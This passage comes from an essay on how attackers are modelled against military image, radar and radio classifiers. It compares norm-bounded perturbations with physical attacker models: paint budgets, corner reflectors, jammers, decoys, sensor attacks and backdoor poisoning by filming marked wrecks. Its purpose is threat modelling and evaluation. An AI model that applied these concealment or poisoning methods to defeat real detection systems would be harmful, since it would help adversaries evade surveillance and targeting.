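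For a linear model, the earlier formula for the largest possible shift, ε × m × n, also gives a certificate. If the model answers "truck" whenever its total is above zero, no perturbation within ε can change that answer as long as ε is smaller than the total divided by m × n. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.001 and a total of 5, the certified radius is 5/150.5, or about 0.033, slightly more than 8/255.

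Neural networks have no such simple formula, and exact calculation is infeasible for large ones, so most certification methods use cautious estimates. Croce and colleagues note that these often understate robustness considerably, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. The share of pictures with a certificate for the correct label is thus a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best uncertified defences often appeared to offer orders of magnitude more robustness than anyone could prove.

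Even a perfect certificate covers only changes within its radius, as measured by its own norm. An L-infinity certificate with a radius of 8/255 does not cover the rewritten square in the earlier example, or a coat of paint that changes any pixel value by more than 8/255.

Proofs also generally cover a particular set of pictures, and Carlini and colleagues stress that they establish nothing about any others. A drone with a fast enough computer could compute a new certificate for each frame, but that would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, since even a model that labels everything a truck would receive a certificate of unlimited radius on every picture.

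### Which errors matter, and how often attackers come

In the 2018 critique, Goodfellow dissents from the paper's argument that a model which errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thinks volume is mostly irrelevant and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, picks exactly one altered copy of each picture for a given epsilon. Goodfellow notes that these altered copies take up no volume among possible images, so random sampling would practically never hit one. Yet an attacker finds them in a single step, and most undefended models get them wrong.

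This is a good argument against judging security by ordinary test errors alone. It is a weaker argument for norm bounds, because large changes can have the same properties. A camouflage net that reliably hid trucks from several models would be as serious by Goodfellow's criteria as any faint pattern, and probably easier to use.

Goodfellow advises choosing a model for the conditions in which it will be used, including how often attackers are likely to be present. In most cases, a realistic assumption lies between no attacks and constant attacks. The earlier 7.1% threshold comes from a plot of this kind, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from Kannan and colleagues. The plot compares an undefended model with two that were trained on both ordinary and attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training. One of the two also used adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences during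 training between the model's scores for a picture and its scores for the attacked copy.

The earlier break-even calculation can also be solved for p, the share of inputs that are attacks. With equal costs, a defence that loses g points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains h points on attacked ones pays when

p > g / (g + h).

A threshold of 7.1% means that h is about 13 times g, so logit pairing gained roughly 13 points under attack for each point it lost on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training without logit pairing beat the undefended model under attack and beat logit pairing on ordinary pictures, but at every attack rate either the undefended model or logit pairing had a higher overall score.

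The 7.1% figure is too unreliable to use for planning, although the method of choosing by attack rate is still valid. The plot assumes a 10-step attack, and Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of up to that length. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the publicly released models with the same limit of 16/255 but up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their figures came from different, unreleased models. If those models are equally weak, h is close to zero and no attack rate justifies the defence.

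More recent data allow the same calculation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of normally trained models. The table uses the average loss in accuracy relative to normally trained models of the same or a closely related design. The last column assumes equal costs and an undefended model that gets every attacked picture wrong.

| Test | Points lost on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Attack rate at which the defence breaks even |
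|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 3.5 | 76.4% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 7.6 | 53.4% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity limit 4/255 | 8.5 | 46.7% | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 17.5 | 32.1% | 35.2% |

These rates count only attacks of the tested kind and size, not the paint and netting that a truck's crew would use.

### What the defenders concede

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, review a decade of this work and judge that robustness to small changes is largely unsolved and that many tests of defences are careless. They worry most about research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where no comparably simple problem exists. Researchers there have no agreed limit on what an attacker may type and no reliable automatic way to recognize a successful attack, and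 people still find better attacks than software does. Rando and colleagues recommend looking for well-defined sub-problems, following the example of norm-bounded images. They also want each paper to state whether it studies a real security weakness or tries to advance scientific understanding.

They argue that a field that cannot solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving broader ones. That is plausible, but the toy problem was meant to lead to harder ones, so slow progress also counts against it. Gilmer and colleagues had already complained in 2018 that the best solutions essentially trained models on the metric and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

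Researchers who defend norm bounds treat them as a minimum test, not as a description of a real enemy. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and Kannan and colleagues wrote that their defence could not yet secure a real system. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to model a realistic adversary and justify any norm limit. For defences meant to work generally, they recommend adding rotations, shifts and common image corruptions to the tests.

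Carlini and colleagues expect a model that fails against small changes to fail against realistic attacks too. Nearly all normally trained models fail against small changes, so this empirical claim does not help a buyer of military systems choose between them. The buyer needs a stronger claim to hold, that between two models equally accurate on ordinary pictures, the one that better withstands small changes also tends to do better against patches, paint and unfamiliar views. Researchers can check part of this with digital attacks alone, for instance on MultiRobustBench, which ranks CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack, but paint and unfamiliar views require tests with real objects and sensors.

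## The case for defining the adversary by what it physically controls

A test with real trucks and cameras needs a rule about what the attacker may do. Epsilon cannot provide one, because a crew repainting a truck has no way to limit the change to 8/255. The rule can instead list what the enemy can touch, with limits set by materials, area, time and exposure to danger. The five action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues describe what must remain true of an input, and this list adds who could produce it.

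The attacker's problem changes accordingly. Let a be everything the attacker does to the scene, c the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light, and s(a, c) the image that the sensor then records. The attacker has to

maximize E[L(s(a, c), y)], with c drawn from C and a in A,

where L and y are the loss and the correct label, as before, C is the range of conditions and A is the action space. Unlike in expectation over transformation, nothing here keeps the altered object close to the original. Everything depends on A, and a tester can fill it in by asking soldiers what a crew is able to do.

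Some recent papers define attackers by what they physically control. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attacker who scratches a camera lens so that the software behind it misjudges distances. While preparing the attack, the attacker knows the approximate focal length, aperture and sensor size and can query a substitute model. Once the camera is in use, the attacker cannot change the scratch or access the electronics, software, model or data. Readers can tell from this description that someone who gets access to the camera once could carry out the attack.

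### Six levels of control

The table starts with what is closest to the vehicle and ends with what is closest to the model.

| What the attacker controls | Who could plausibly hold that control in war | What replaces epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| The target's surface and shape | The vehicle's crew or its depot | Area covered, number of materials, hours of work |
| Objects near the target | Any unit that holds the ground | Number and size of objects, distance from the target |
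| Light or heat directed at the scene | A unit with emitters and a power supply | Power per square metre, minutes before conditions change |
| Energy directed at the sensor | An air defence or electronic warfare unit | Power that reaches the sensor, seconds on target |
| The data link | A signals or cyber unit | Number of frames altered, duration of access |
| The training data | An intelligence service, or any army that the enemy films | Share of training samples, time until the next retraining |

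The crew has the most freedom to change the truck itself. A patch is the quickest change, since the crew only has to print and attach it, but Wang and colleagues note that it works only from a particular view and fits badly on surfaces that aren't flat. A camouflage texture wraps around the whole vehicle. Researchers often add two penalties when they design either one. The non-printability score rises as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can produce. The total variation term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises abrupt changes that a camera is unlikely to capture accurately.

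An army could state the same limits as a number of paints and the smallest area a crew can paint neatly. Suppose the crew has four paints and works in 10-centimetre squares. One side of a truck, 6 metres by 2.5, has 1,500 squares and therefore 4^1500 possible patterns, so having only four paints hardly restricts the search for a good one. Time restricts the crew much more. At ten seconds per square, one side takes over four hours, and a crew with one hour can paint only 360 squares. This limit on painted area works like an L0 limit on the truck's surface.

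A unit can also place objects on and around the truck without altering it. *SAIPAS* (2025) sets out a full attacker model for synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radio echoes. The attacker places corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar back towards its source, on the target and on the ground nearby. The attacker knows the recognition model and the radar's specifications, and has time to work out each reflector's position and orientation. Unlike in earlier attacks, the attacker does not know the radar's viewing angle. This makes the attacker model more realistic, since a unit on the ground may not know the radar's flight path.

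*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack on cars that share laser-scanner readings. The attacker builds an object that returns different echoes in different directions, so that an honest car seems to be reporting something false and the others stop trusting it. The attacker may choose the object's shape, position and orientation, and may tow it, mount it on a vehicle or leave it at a kerb or construction site. Drones that pool their detections might be vulnerable to the same attack. However, the paper assumes that the attacker knows the defence logic and its thresholds when preparing the attack, which an enemy would first have to find out.

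An attacker can project light onto a target without touching it. Wang and colleagues call such attacks controllable and stealthy but point out that ambient light weakens them. As a rough estimate, a 5,000-lumen projector lighting 10 square metres adds 500 lux, while direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux. In sunlight, the pattern changes the brightness by only 0.5%, or about one step out of 255 for a white surface near the top of the camera's brightness range. The projector works far better at night, but it also shows the enemy where to look. Fuel and weather similarly limit heaters.

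Attacks on the sensor can use sound or radio waves. *See No Evil* (2025) examines systems that track several objects matching a verbal description. Sound makes tiny mechanical sensors in the camera vibrate, which blurs the picture, while electromagnetic interference adds patterned noise. The paper assumes the attacker knows the model and can calculate how the sensor will respond. In war, the attack is limited by how much energy reaches the camera. Sound and unfocused radio waves weaken with the square of the distance, so a device that works at 1 metre needs 250,000 times the power at 500 metres. A laser beam spreads much less, but someone has to keep it aimed at a moving drone. Scratching the lens requires physical access but no power, so it would suit an agent in a factory or repair depot.

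Encryption and the risk of discovery limit what an intruder in the data link or ground station can do. Epsilon may still be useful here as an estimate of what an analyst or monitoring software would detect.

An army can control some of its opponent's training data without hacking anything. If developers train a drone on footage of enemy vehicles, as an expert cited by the BBC says of the Hornet, the army that owns the vehicles decides what they look like on film, but not how the developers label them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), calls poisoning without control of the labels clean-label poisoning. It also describes backdoor attacks, in which a pattern placed in the training data later triggers an error, so the attacker needs some control over what the model sees both in training and in use. An army could, hypothetically, paint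 a mark on wrecks for some months, let the enemy film them and label them as wrecks, and then paint the same mark on working trucks. The mark would have to appear in enough of the footage to affect the model.

The six levels are not nested, so a model that withstands an intruder in the data link may still fail against a crew with paint. Within each level, larger budgets include smaller ones. For example, a crew allowed to paint 4 square metres can also paint only 2. The earlier inequality R(T) ≤ R(S) therefore holds within each level, and a tester can plot accuracy against painted area as researchers plot it against epsilon.

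### What existing taxonomies leave out

Existing taxonomies mostly sort attacks by method or by the part of the system they affect. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker on a predictive model may have: control of the training data, control of the test data, control of the model, control of the source code, query access, and a limit on control over labels. Painting a truck and rewriting an image file both count as control of the test data, although different units would carry them out and different defences would stop them. Their taxonomy covers physical attacks in a paragraph under white-box attacks, and it puts radar, laser and infrared images in the same class as ordinary photographs.

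The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues report can be described fairly well by what the attacker physically controlled. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. According to prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get past the same service in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. An attacker who wears a wig needs control over what the camera sees but no knowledge of the model.

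MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of techniques against AI systems, comes closer to what an army needs. Its July 2026 version has an entry for attackers who can reach the place where a system collects its data. Another covers physical tools, including printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs for disrupting sensors. These two entries span the first four levels of control, but neither gives a range, power or working time, so a reader can't tell whether a given unit could use the tools.

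MITRE also describes flooding a system with chaff, data that causes extra detections and wastes analysts' time. It labels this technique "feasible", physical access "demonstrated" and poisoned training data "realized". Armies have long used decoys for much the same purpose, so the "feasible" label probably reflects a focus on company computer systems. The *Physical Environment Access* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, lists no artifacts, the entries that link an attack to possible defences.

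Wang and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on physical attacks and sorted the attacks by type (patches, camouflage textures and optical attacks) and by whether the attacker modifies the object. Their classification covers attacks on the target's surface well, but it leaves out decoys, reflectors and netting placed beside the target, because the survey defines physical attacks as changes to the target object's part of the image.

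Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take a broader scope in *Safety in Embodied AI*, drawing on over 500 papers about robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the world. They sort attacks by the layer of the system they affect, from perception to planning and action. Within perception, they separate attacks on sensors from adversarial examples, which they divide into digital and physical. The line between digital and physical can be unclear. Li and colleagues list a 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, which hides people from a detector, as a digital attack, while *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) discusses the same work under physical attacks. Stating who has to put the patch where would settle how to classify it. Their examples are also civilian, mainly driving, health care and robots that work with people.

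Two further surveys of physical AI are broader. *Physical AI* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers manufacturing, household services, public infrastructure and laboratories, but has no chapter on warfare. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in a separate work with the same short title, concentrate on robots that handle objects. They judge a robot by whether the whole task succeeds, because a robot that has closed its gripper has not necessarily picked up the cup. The same standard can be applied to drones, where hiding a truck in one video frame is not yet a success for its crew.

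In July 2026, the think tank RAND published a different kind of scheme, which starts from weaknesses in the system instead of attackers. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) break generative AI into parts, from training data through the internal layers to the user interface, and identify 31 classes of vulnerability. They rate training data as the greatest overall risk and consider many of the weaknesses only partly repairable. Both findings may well apply to military detectors, but the scheme doesn't cover them. An ordinary detector on a drone isn't generative, and the scheme deals with attacks through prompts and retrieved documents rather than paint on physical objects.

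### A threat statement for a parked truck

A written threat statement for one case shows what these taxonomies leave unspecified. The defender is an army that flies a small drone with a colour camera and a thermal camera, and wants to know how far to trust its detector. The attacker is the crew of a parked truck. The second column describes the same truck photographed by a satellite in ordinary daylight images. All figures are illustrative.

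| Item | Small drone | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide the truck | Hide the truck |
| Control | The truck's surface and the ground within 20 metres; four paints, one net, four decoys; four people for two hours | The same, but only what is visible from above matters |
| Knowledge | The model and cameras of a captured drone; no view of the live output | The time of each pass and the approximate resolution; no copy of the model |
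| Observers | Software on both cameras, and an operator while the link holds | Software, then analysts who can return to the picture later |
| Duration | Ten minutes of video, at any time of day | Ten pictures over two weeks |
| Success | In nine of ten flights, the system never confirms a truck | Nobody reports a truck from any of the ten pictures |

The crew might instead want the software to label the truck as something harmless, and the statement then has to specify which labels count. *SAIPAS* counts any wrong class as a success for the attacker, but a crew gains nothing if the software mistakes its truck for a tank. The crew might also want to add false targets. If the drone can attack only one object and cannot tell the truck from four decoys, it picks the truck one time in five.

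Physical control and knowledge of the model may belong to different people. The crew paints the pattern, while a laboratory at home may have an intact captured drone and design the pattern. MITRE notes that an attacker can check an attack once on an offline copy and then use it against many devices running the same model. The defender can make such a copy less useful by updating the model, so the threat model should include the age of the captured version.

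Each camera needs its own list of materials. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse*, methods from visible-light attacks are useful for infrared ones but do not resolve the constraints specific to infrared. The defender also has to evaluate the cameras together. Suppose the crew's measures fool the colour camera on 80% of flights and the thermal camera on 50%, and either camera alone can raise the alarm. The crew then has to fool both cameras on the same flight, which happens on 40% of flights if the failures are independent and on between 30% and 50% if they are not.

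The viewing conditions should come from the drone's actual flights. Wang and colleagues list widely used settings for simulated variation that rotate the pattern by at most 15 degrees either way, but a truck seen from above can point in any direction.

The criterion of success can change the result completely. Suppose a crew's camouflage defeats the detector in 99% of the 6,000 frames in a ten-minute video shot at ten frames per second. If the frames are independent and a single detection alerts the operator, the crew has practically no chance of staying hidden. If the software instead requires three detections in a row, the chance of an alert is about 0.6%. Real frames are not independent, since the same view tends to produce the same error, so neither figure is a forecast. But an army cannot judge whether the camouflage works from a paper that reports only the 99%.

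For the satellite, the success rate per picture is a more relevant measure, because each pass may yield only one picture. The crew also knows roughly when the satellite will come, so the simplest defence may be to drive into a barn beforehand. But the pictures stay in an archive, and analysts may run a better model on them next year. An attack with a 90% chance of success on each picture also has only a 35% chance of succeeding on all of ten pictures, if the results are independent. A complete statement for the satellite would also include a second attacker with access to the data.

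Ordinary paint makes little difference to a radar satellite's images, so the crew would need reflectors like those in *SAIPAS* and enough time to position them.

### Comparison and proof

Critics may object that such statements are too specific. A result for one truck, four paints and a certain drone may provide no information about another truck, whereas any researcher can repeat a test at 8/255.

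One response is to describe the attacker more generally. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) replaces Lp norms with an attacker who knows which objects are in the scene and can alter any part of a detection, such as its position, size or orientation, whether through a false signal, a physical object or a break-in. This definition works well for testing the software that receives the detections against every false report, whatever its cause. It cannot help a buyer compare two detectors, because it assumes that the detector has already failed.

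Another response is to keep the statement specific and have everyone use the same one. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that answer questions about physical scenes, assumes the same attacker in all its tests. Neither attacks nor defences may use the model's internals. The attacker prepares each case once, with substitute models or other tools, and gets one attempt with no trial queries. These rules make scores comparable, but they describe a weaker attacker than an army that has captured a drone.

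An army could set its own rules in the same way, but testing would cost far more than running software. Three vehicles, four backgrounds, four distances and three times of day make 144 combinations, so ten flights for each would mean 1,440 flights. Even then, if the crew stayed hidden in nine of the ten flights for one combination, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and almost 100%. Simulation is cheaper, but its results also depend on how well the simulator reproduces paint, light and sensors.

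Robustness can be proved against attackers with some physical limits. Suppose a classifier cuts each picture into 20 vertical strips, labels each strip separately and takes a vote. The truck fills 14 strips, which vote "truck", and the other six vote for something else. Each strip shows half a metre of the truck, so a patch one metre wide touches at most three strips. Even if all three switch to the runner-up, "truck" still wins by 11 to 9, whatever the pattern on the patch. This certificate limits the area an attacker can change, where a norm-based certificate uses epsilon. It fails if the drone flies close enough for the patch to touch a fourth strip, which would allow a tie, or if the crew repaints the whole truck. Norm-based certificates also fail when the attacker exceeds their limit, but they require no assumption about distance.

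The objection is therefore stronger on cost than on principle. A more serious problem is that the defender usually writes the list of physical means the enemy may use. An army that wants its drone to pass can limit the enemy to two paints and an hour, and the test will still look realistic. An epsilon of 8/255 may be arbitrary, but others would notice if a buyer lowered it for a favoured product. Lists of physical means need a comparable safeguard, such as a separate team that writes them, plays the enemy and may add any material it can obtain.

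## The case that physical attacks are a minor threat too

An enemy may gain little by repainting a truck or surrounding it with metal reflectors. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require too much knowledge of the target and that most ways of delivering them are impractical. Older methods of concealment are often cheaper and work better.

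In their near-future scenario, the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, synthetic aperture radar and receivers that intercept radio signals. People can look at only a small share of the data, so AI models search it first, fusion software compares their detections, and people review the positive ones. The enemy can hide the asset or put out decoys, but Zhang and colleagues study only hiding.

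Zhang and colleagues also exclude digital attacks from their scenario. To change pixels or recorded signals, the enemy would first have to break into the US military's network, and from there it could also launch more destructive attacks. The enemy in the scenario therefore has to change the asset, its surroundings or its transmissions. They do not conclude that digital attacks are harmless, and they accept that an intruder could subtly corrupt the data while keeping its access.

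Their own experiment does little to support the argument about knowledge. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who guessed the design wrongly and used separate training data still reduced it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore gave it little protection, although gathering such data would take an enemy time and money.

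The sceptical case depends mostly on the difficulty of making physical attacks work in the field. In RAND's drone trial, printed patches on a Jeep stopped working above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect the original results were cherry-picked.

### Changing a radar image

To brighten part of a synthetic aperture radar image, the enemy has to send more energy back to the radar. The simplest tool is a corner reflector made of three metal plates at right angles. For square plates with edge a and a radar of wavelength λ, the largest radar cross-section, a measure of how strong the echo is, is

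σ = 12πa⁴/λ².

A corner reflector made of three square 30-centimetre plates has a peak radar cross-section of about 313 square metres at 9.6 gigahertz. Doubling the plates' edge length makes the cross-section 16 times larger, so plate size plays a role similar to epsilon, the limit on perturbation size in a norm-bounded attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors by adding them digitally to images from MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images that shows ten types of vehicle, most of them military. They used a version with the vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector both locates vehicles and identifies their type correctly.

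| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 0.57 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 0.57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 0.32 |
| The same, after retraining the detector | 0.56 |

Zhang and colleagues call reflectors a poor tactical choice. The defender can retrain the model, and the bright spots may prompt it to send a camera for a closer look.

Retraining helps only once the defender knows about the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks designed to hide objects are hard to detect, because a missed vehicle raises no alarm. Their test of the retrained detector also placed the reflector at the centre of the vehicle again, whereas a real enemy could move it. They searched for the best positions for three reflectors on only a few images.

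*SAIPAS*, the 2025 study of reflectors placed without knowledge of the radar's viewing angle, searches for positions much more thoroughly. It measures the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Four optimized reflectors, each covering a quarter of the compass, achieved 69.1%, compared with 7.4% for four with the same coverage but random positions. Three optimized reflectors reached 40.7% and eight reached 82.2%.

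The gap between 69.1% and 7.4% counts against RAND's conclusion that AI adds no exploitable weakness of its own to radar systems. The metal is the same in both cases, so most of the effect comes from positions that exploit the classifier. However, the attack makes the classifier mislabel a vehicle already centred in the image and does not hide the vehicle. Mislabelling might be enough if the defender is searching for one type of asset. It is unclear whether retraining would defeat the optimized positions.

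*SAIPAS* also supports the sceptics' doubts about delivering an attack in the field. It tests the attack only in simulations, which leave out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. The crew would have to place each reflector precisely, perhaps where it blocks a moving part or an optical sight, and realign all of them after moving the vehicle. According to *SAIPAS*, nobody has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on this kind of radar.

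The dataset weakens both results. All MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a model may learn to recognize the background instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that radar classifiers rely heavily on the background, which can make them appear more robust than they are.

### Jamming the radar

The enemy can also transmit its own signals. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a pattern that darkens ships in radar images. It reduced a detector's mAP at a 50% overlap threshold from 0.979 to 0.372. The share of missed ships rose from 4% to 41%, so the detector still found most of them. False alarms rose from 0.04 to about one per image, which could attract attention.

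Zhang, Qin and Wang suggest producing the pattern with a jammer, but they only subtracted it from finished images. Doing this physically would be much harder, because a jammer can darken a ship's echo only by partly cancelling it. If the jammer's signal is as strong as the echo but its phase is off from exactly opposite by an angle θ, the remaining amplitude is 2 sin(θ/2) times the original. At 60 degrees the amplitude is unchanged, and beyond that the jammer makes the ship brighter. For a 9.6-gigahertz radar, 60 degrees is a timing error of about 17 trillionths of a second.

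*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) also describes synthetic aperture radar as inherently hard to jam, although it cites several studies that report deceiving such radar. One uses a network of jammers to work out the radar's exact position from the arrival times of its pulses. In *基于有源干扰机的SAR智能识别对抗方法*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues propose using an active jammer specifically against radar recognition models.

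Zhang and colleagues at RAND leave jammers to a separate study, but they make a strong argument that an enemy able to use one to write false information into a radar image has no reason to settle for noise that fools only software, because false information can fool people too. A plausible counterargument is that fooling only a classifier takes less power or less precise timing, but someone would have to show this with real transmitters.

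Two experiments with real hardware were done at a much smaller scale, and neither comes close to hiding a vehicle from an aircraft. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) simulates attacks on short-range radar imaging using laboratory measurements, with a second radar as the hostile transmitter. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) uses a real metasurface, a panel whose reflections the attacker can control, to imitate the radio traces of a person walking, clapping or sitting down indoors.

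### Disguising a radio signal

RAND's signals experiment concerns intercepted speech. The enemy speaks over an unencrypted radio and alters the sound before transmission, so that software cannot identify the speaker but the intended listener still understands the message. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to compare Carlini and Wagner's adversarial attack, which adds imperceptible noise, with three simple changes to the sound.

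| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Even a 10% reduction in the sampling rate made identification much worse, though people could not hear the difference. The defender could counter this by training its model on several sampling rates or converting all recordings to the lowest one.

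The comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack, however, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool software that turns speech into text, and the experiment used it against software that identifies speakers. Against transcription software, it can make "we plan on retreating" come out as "continue forward", and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it could succeed every time when they fed the altered file directly to the software. The results show that simple changes can be very effective, but a fair comparison would need an attack optimized against speaker identification.

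The stronger objection is that transmission can stop the attack. When Zhang and colleagues played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, the added noise made the attack fail. In another test, even unaltered speech arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe, so that result is better evidence about the radio link than about the attack. Zhang and colleagues also cite FAKEBOB, a newer attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries to the model and succeeded over the air in 70% to 100% of tests. They object that researchers typically test such attacks in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but they concede that attacks on speech systems could be approaching operational relevance.

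RAND did not study signals from radars or other electronic equipment, where the enemy would have to alter the waveform itself. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, from China's National University of Defense Technology, attack models that recognize different kinds of radar jamming. A jammer can create false targets by recording a radar's pulse and sending back delayed copies. They add a small change δ to this signal x so that the model misidentifies the jamming:

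maximize E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is a substitute model, L and y are the loss and correct label as before, and T is a random combination of time shift, phase rotation and noise. The signal also has to pass the receiver's matched filter, which detects copies of the pulse the radar sent, so a change that spoils the match would weaken the false targets. In simulations, Xing and colleagues avoided any loss in peak strength and improved the average success rate against unfamiliar models by about 10% over the best earlier method.

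Their epsilon has a physical justification, unlike the usual limit for photographs, because it reflects the range of signal strengths the transmitter can produce and the amount of extra energy that might alert the receiver. A norm bound can therefore be part of a realistic threat model when the attacker generates the signal. But Xing and colleagues did not transmit anything, so their work does not answer RAND's main objection. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) addresses another task that RAND did not test, recognizing a transmitter by tiny imperfections in its hardware.

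### Agreement between sensors

Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion to make attacks much harder, since a printed patch that fools a camera would not fool a radar or a radio receiver. They did not test this, but they examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her previous track each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

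Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a continuous record of each object, even when its label changes. The crash supports that advice and also shows that several sensors can fail on the same unusual object. But it involved no attacker, so it cannot show how much fusion hinders one.

The rule for combining detections affects how much harder fusion makes it to hide. The table assumes the enemy fools each sensor independently with the same probability. In the last column, the asset also keeps its radio off, so the receiver has nothing to detect.

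| Chance of fooling each sensor | Hidden if any one detection raises the alarm | Hidden if two of three sensors must agree | Hidden if two must agree and the radio is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 22% | 51% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% | 91% |

When sensors decide by majority vote, an enemy that can fool each one 70% of the time stays hidden more often than it would from a single sensor. Radio silence, which requires no knowledge of AI, helps it further. Zhang and colleagues warn that a simple majority vote may be inadequate, and the additional missed detections are another reason to avoid it when searching for hidden objects.

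They also wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, which was already out of date in 2022. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues placed a single simulated object on car roofs, and the cars escaped detection more than half the time. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that Cao and colleagues fooled both camera and lidar with real 3D-printed objects in over 90% of cases. It also describes an object that attacks camera, lidar and radar together, with a smooth metal surface that deflects the radar signal and a colour patch that misleads the camera.

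In real-world trials reported in *CDUPatch* (2025), one printed patch hid vehicles from both visible-light and infrared detectors. The attacker may not have to fool every sensor, because some models combine the sensors' raw data before deciding what is there. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on models that combine camera and lidar data this way, using the camera alone.

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that researchers have rarely targeted the fusion step itself. It proposes combining an infrared laser with false lidar signals at 10 to 100 metres. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still tests attacks on only one sensor at a time.

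These studies disprove the claim that one object cannot fool several sensors, but they are weaker evidence about RAND's scenario. A car's sensors sit close together and view the same object at the same moment from a short distance. Military sensors may be on different aircraft and satellites that pass hours apart, and none of these attacks targets both a camera and synthetic aperture radar. However, an army can counter each type of sensor separately instead of relying on one object to fool them all. It can use netting against cameras, reflectors against radar and radio silence against radio receivers, although the reflectors must not reveal what the netting hides.

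### Decoys

RAND left decoys out because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Letting any one of three sensors raise the alarm protects best against hiding, but it is the weakest rule against decoys. Under that rule, a decoy with a 50% chance of fooling each sensor succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 50% if two of the three must agree.

In RAND's scenario, decoys would also use up the time of the people who review detections. Suppose they can check 50 detections a day, and the enemy sets out 500 decoys, half of which fool the software. Even if the software also finds the real asset, the asset is one of 251 detections and has only about a 20% chance of being checked that day.

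Making good decoys may be difficult, since single reflectors placed at random did not lower the detector's score in RAND's experiment. Zhang and colleagues add that the defender could retrain its model on the decoys it discovers. But the enemy can also improve its decoys by watching which ones attract attention, and RAND's finding of low risk does not cover the case where both sides adapt.

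## Does robustness to small perturbations protect against other attacks?

An enemy who keeps changing its paint and decoys will eventually show a detector something it was never trained on. In experiments on photographs, training a model against small changes also helps against other attacks, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and it helps least when a strong pattern covers part of the object. These results fall between the views of researchers who defend norm bounds, who expect such training to help with unfamiliar inputs, and critics, who expect little benefit.

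### Training on attacked pictures

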